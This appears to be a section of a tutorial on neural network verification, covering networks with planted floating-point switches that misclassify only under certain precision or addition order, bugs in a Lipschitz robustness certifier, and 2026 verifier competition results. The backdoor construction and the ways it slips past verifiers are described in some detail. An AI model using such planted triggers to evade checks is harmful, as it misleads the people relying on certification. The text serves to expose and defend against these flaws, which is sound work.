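The order of addition matters because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Starting from 2²⁴, adding 1 and then subtracting 2²⁴ therefore gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, both orders give 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to build networks that give wrong answers only in certain computing environments. They added a unit that computes one of these sums to an MNIST classifier trained to resist L∞ changes of 0.1. The result determines whether the network classifies normally or gives wrong answers. One version was 98.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic.

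Another version reacted to the order of addition. The table gives its accuracy with two software libraries.

| Library and hardware | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

On the same GPU with the same library, the number of images processed together decided whether the classifier worked.

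Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A configuration passed only if it certified none of them. All ten passed on the network in the table but failed on the networks that react to precision. Six failed on a second network that reacts to order. All ten failed on a third, which adds 512 ones to a very large number and then subtracts that number, although none of the eight environments tested had triggered its bad behaviour.

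Most of these failures are correct answers about exact arithmetic rather than floating-point arithmetic. The second and third order-sensitive networks classify normally in exact arithmetic, so "robust" is the right answer to a `real` query. The network in the table misbehaves in exact arithmetic, which is why the verifiers caught it. However, the only verifier configuration that used 32-bit arithmetic was wrong by either standard, because it approved a network that misbehaves in both 64-bit and exact arithmetic.

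The attacker must plant the sum and know roughly where the network will run. Ordinary networks have no such switch, and requiring a margin well above the rounding error protects them, but it doesn't protect a network with a planted switch, which can change the scores by any amount.

Doing the verification in exact arithmetic wouldn't help either, because the program would still round. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic covers the program's output if it follows the program's own order of addition, precision and rounding rules. All three must therefore be fixed and known for the deployment. An easier precaution is to run the test set in the exact deployment environment. This would have exposed a drop from 98% to 0.11% immediately, but it could miss a switch that affects only a few inputs.

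### A certifier that approved fragile images

The verifier itself may contain ordinary bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in the program that Leino and colleagues published to certify their globally robust networks. That program estimates the Lipschitz constant of each layer, multiplies the estimates and compares the result with the margin.

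The first flaw is in the estimate. The program uses power iteration, which should rescale the vector to length 1 after each step. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. For a layer whose only weight is 0.00001, the length after one step is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the added number. The rescaled vector therefore has length 0.09 instead of 1, and the constant the program computes is almost 6% too small.

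Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, because halving the input of a ReLU halves its output, so the network is as fragile as before. But the shrinking weights triggered the bug, and the program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images the program had certified, so the true figure is at most 13.18%.

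The result should have looked suspicious because a network with no robustness training had a certified accuracy only 0.03 points below its ordinary accuracy, while Leino and colleagues' own network, trained for this radius, reached a certified accuracy of 62.8%. Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, so attacking the certified images is a good test of any certifier.

The second flaw is that the program skipped every class whose score equalled the winner's when comparing the winning class with its rivals. If all scores were equal, no rivals remained and the program certified the input at any radius. Anderson and colleagues' small network has such a tie at x = 4/3, which is on the decision boundary, so the true radius there is 0. Tobler and colleagues could use gradient search to find inputs for which image classifiers give every class the same score.

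The third flaw is rounding. For weights around 10⁻³⁸, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified everything.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it meets a formal definition of robustness. The replacement calculates with exact fractions. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, it certified 95.74% of images at radius 0.3, against 95.76% for the flawed program, so the bugs made little difference to networks that nobody had tampered with. The stronger guarantee takes longer to obtain, since computing the constants took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

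The proof assumes some standard facts of linear algebra and treats the network only as a function on real numbers. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which excludes N because of its constant 0.5.

### Why an estimate from below inflates the radius

Even a correct implementation of power iteration is unsafe for certificates. It measures how much the layer's matrix stretches one vector at a time, so its estimate may be below the largest stretch but never above it. Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant that is too small overstates the certified radius.

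Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which starts from the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. This value is never smaller than the true constant. The method then replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, computes the same quantity and takes a root to undo the squaring. The table compares the methods on the earlier example, the matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Its true constant is 2, and the margin is set so that this constant would certify a radius of exactly 1.

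| Estimate | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Radius | Gram iteration | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1.58 | 1.26 | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| second | 1.96 | 1.02 | 2.03 | 0.98 |
| third | 1.997 | 1.001 | 2.001 | 0.9995 |

Both methods converge quickly here, but the radii in the third column are all too large, while those in the last column are safe. If power iteration starts from (0, 1), it never leaves that direction, so the estimate stays at 1 and the radius at 2 however long the program runs. A random start makes this unlikely, but a start close to (0, 1) still delays convergence. Errors also multiply across layers. If the estimates for eight layers are each 1% too low, the radius is about 8% too large.

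### What verifiers settled in 2026

In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Almost a third of the questions came from one benchmark of small text classifiers, and it settled all of those. It settled 91% of the rest.

The table gives its results on selected benchmarks. The two that compare runs or networks are in a separate track for benchmarks that received fewer votes.

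| Property | Questions | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| robustness of small text classifiers | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| robustness on CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| robustness of networks with certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| robustness of small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| robustness of traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
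| robustness of an image classifier with 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| comparison of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure | 50 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The largest network caused no timeouts, partly because some of its properties allow changes to only a few pixels, while tools left 77 questions open on transformers with about 70,000 weights. The choice of test images also affects these rates. The transformer benchmark excludes images that a simple method could verify and images that an attack could fool. None of the published benchmark descriptions includes a Lipschitz limit, so the competition gives no evidence about how well tools verify one.

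A much simpler tool, SuperSimple, runs one standard attack and then one round of linear bounds. It settled 1,551 questions, or 46%, but gave 14 incorrect answers.

### How the competition finds wrong answers

When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it with fixed software versions. If it is valid, the tool that claimed a proof loses points. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

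A tool called ACT reported all 200 transformer properties as proved, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks in the competition. On another benchmark, ACT's answers to seven of the eight violated properties were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. ACT may be unusually good at transformers, or some of its proofs may be false. The competition results don't establish which, because the transformer benchmark's developers had already removed most images with adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

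The other tool, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports "unsatisfiable" if it finds no violation. This doesn't prove that no violation exists, and the tool's own description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". It still got full marks on two benchmarks, with 79 properties reported as proved, because its answers matched those of the other tools.

Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. One turns 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks, so the right answer for each is known in advance. All 14 of SuperSimple's errors occurred on this benchmark. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result occurred on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions and had no incorrect results. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

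Passing all such tests doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, and an answer of "unsatisfiable" alone gives an outsider nothing to check. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### What a verification report must state

Another person can judge a verified property only if the report identifies the network, exactly what the tool checked, and the conditions of the check. The right-hand column gives an example for N.

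| Item | Entry for N |
|---|---|
| Network | file name and checksum, ONNX version; no preprocessing outside the file |
| Input region | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, ends included, in the sensor's own unit; no clipping needed |
| Reason for the region | measured range of the sensor in use |
| Requirement | y1 > y2 for every x in the region; class 1 is the network's own choice at x = 0 |
| Query | VNN-LIB 2.0 file, asserting y1 ≤ y2; "unsatisfiable" means proved |
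| Numbers | `real`; the deployed program uses 32-bit numbers, with rounding error below 0.0000001 and a margin of at least 0.5 |
| Deployment | hardware, library versions and number of inputs processed together |
| Verifier | name, version, settings, arithmetic precision and time limit |
| Result | proved; a checkable proof file if the tool produces one |
| Tests of the query | satisfiable without the output condition; satisfiable when the constant 0.5 becomes −3 |

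Results for a set of test images should include the number of images for which the property was proved, violated or left unsettled, whether misclassified images are counted, and the counterexamples. If the input region depends on a norm, its description should include the norm, the radius and the pixel scale. A Lipschitz certificate should also include the value of the constant, the method used to compute it, and whether that method gives an upper or lower bound.
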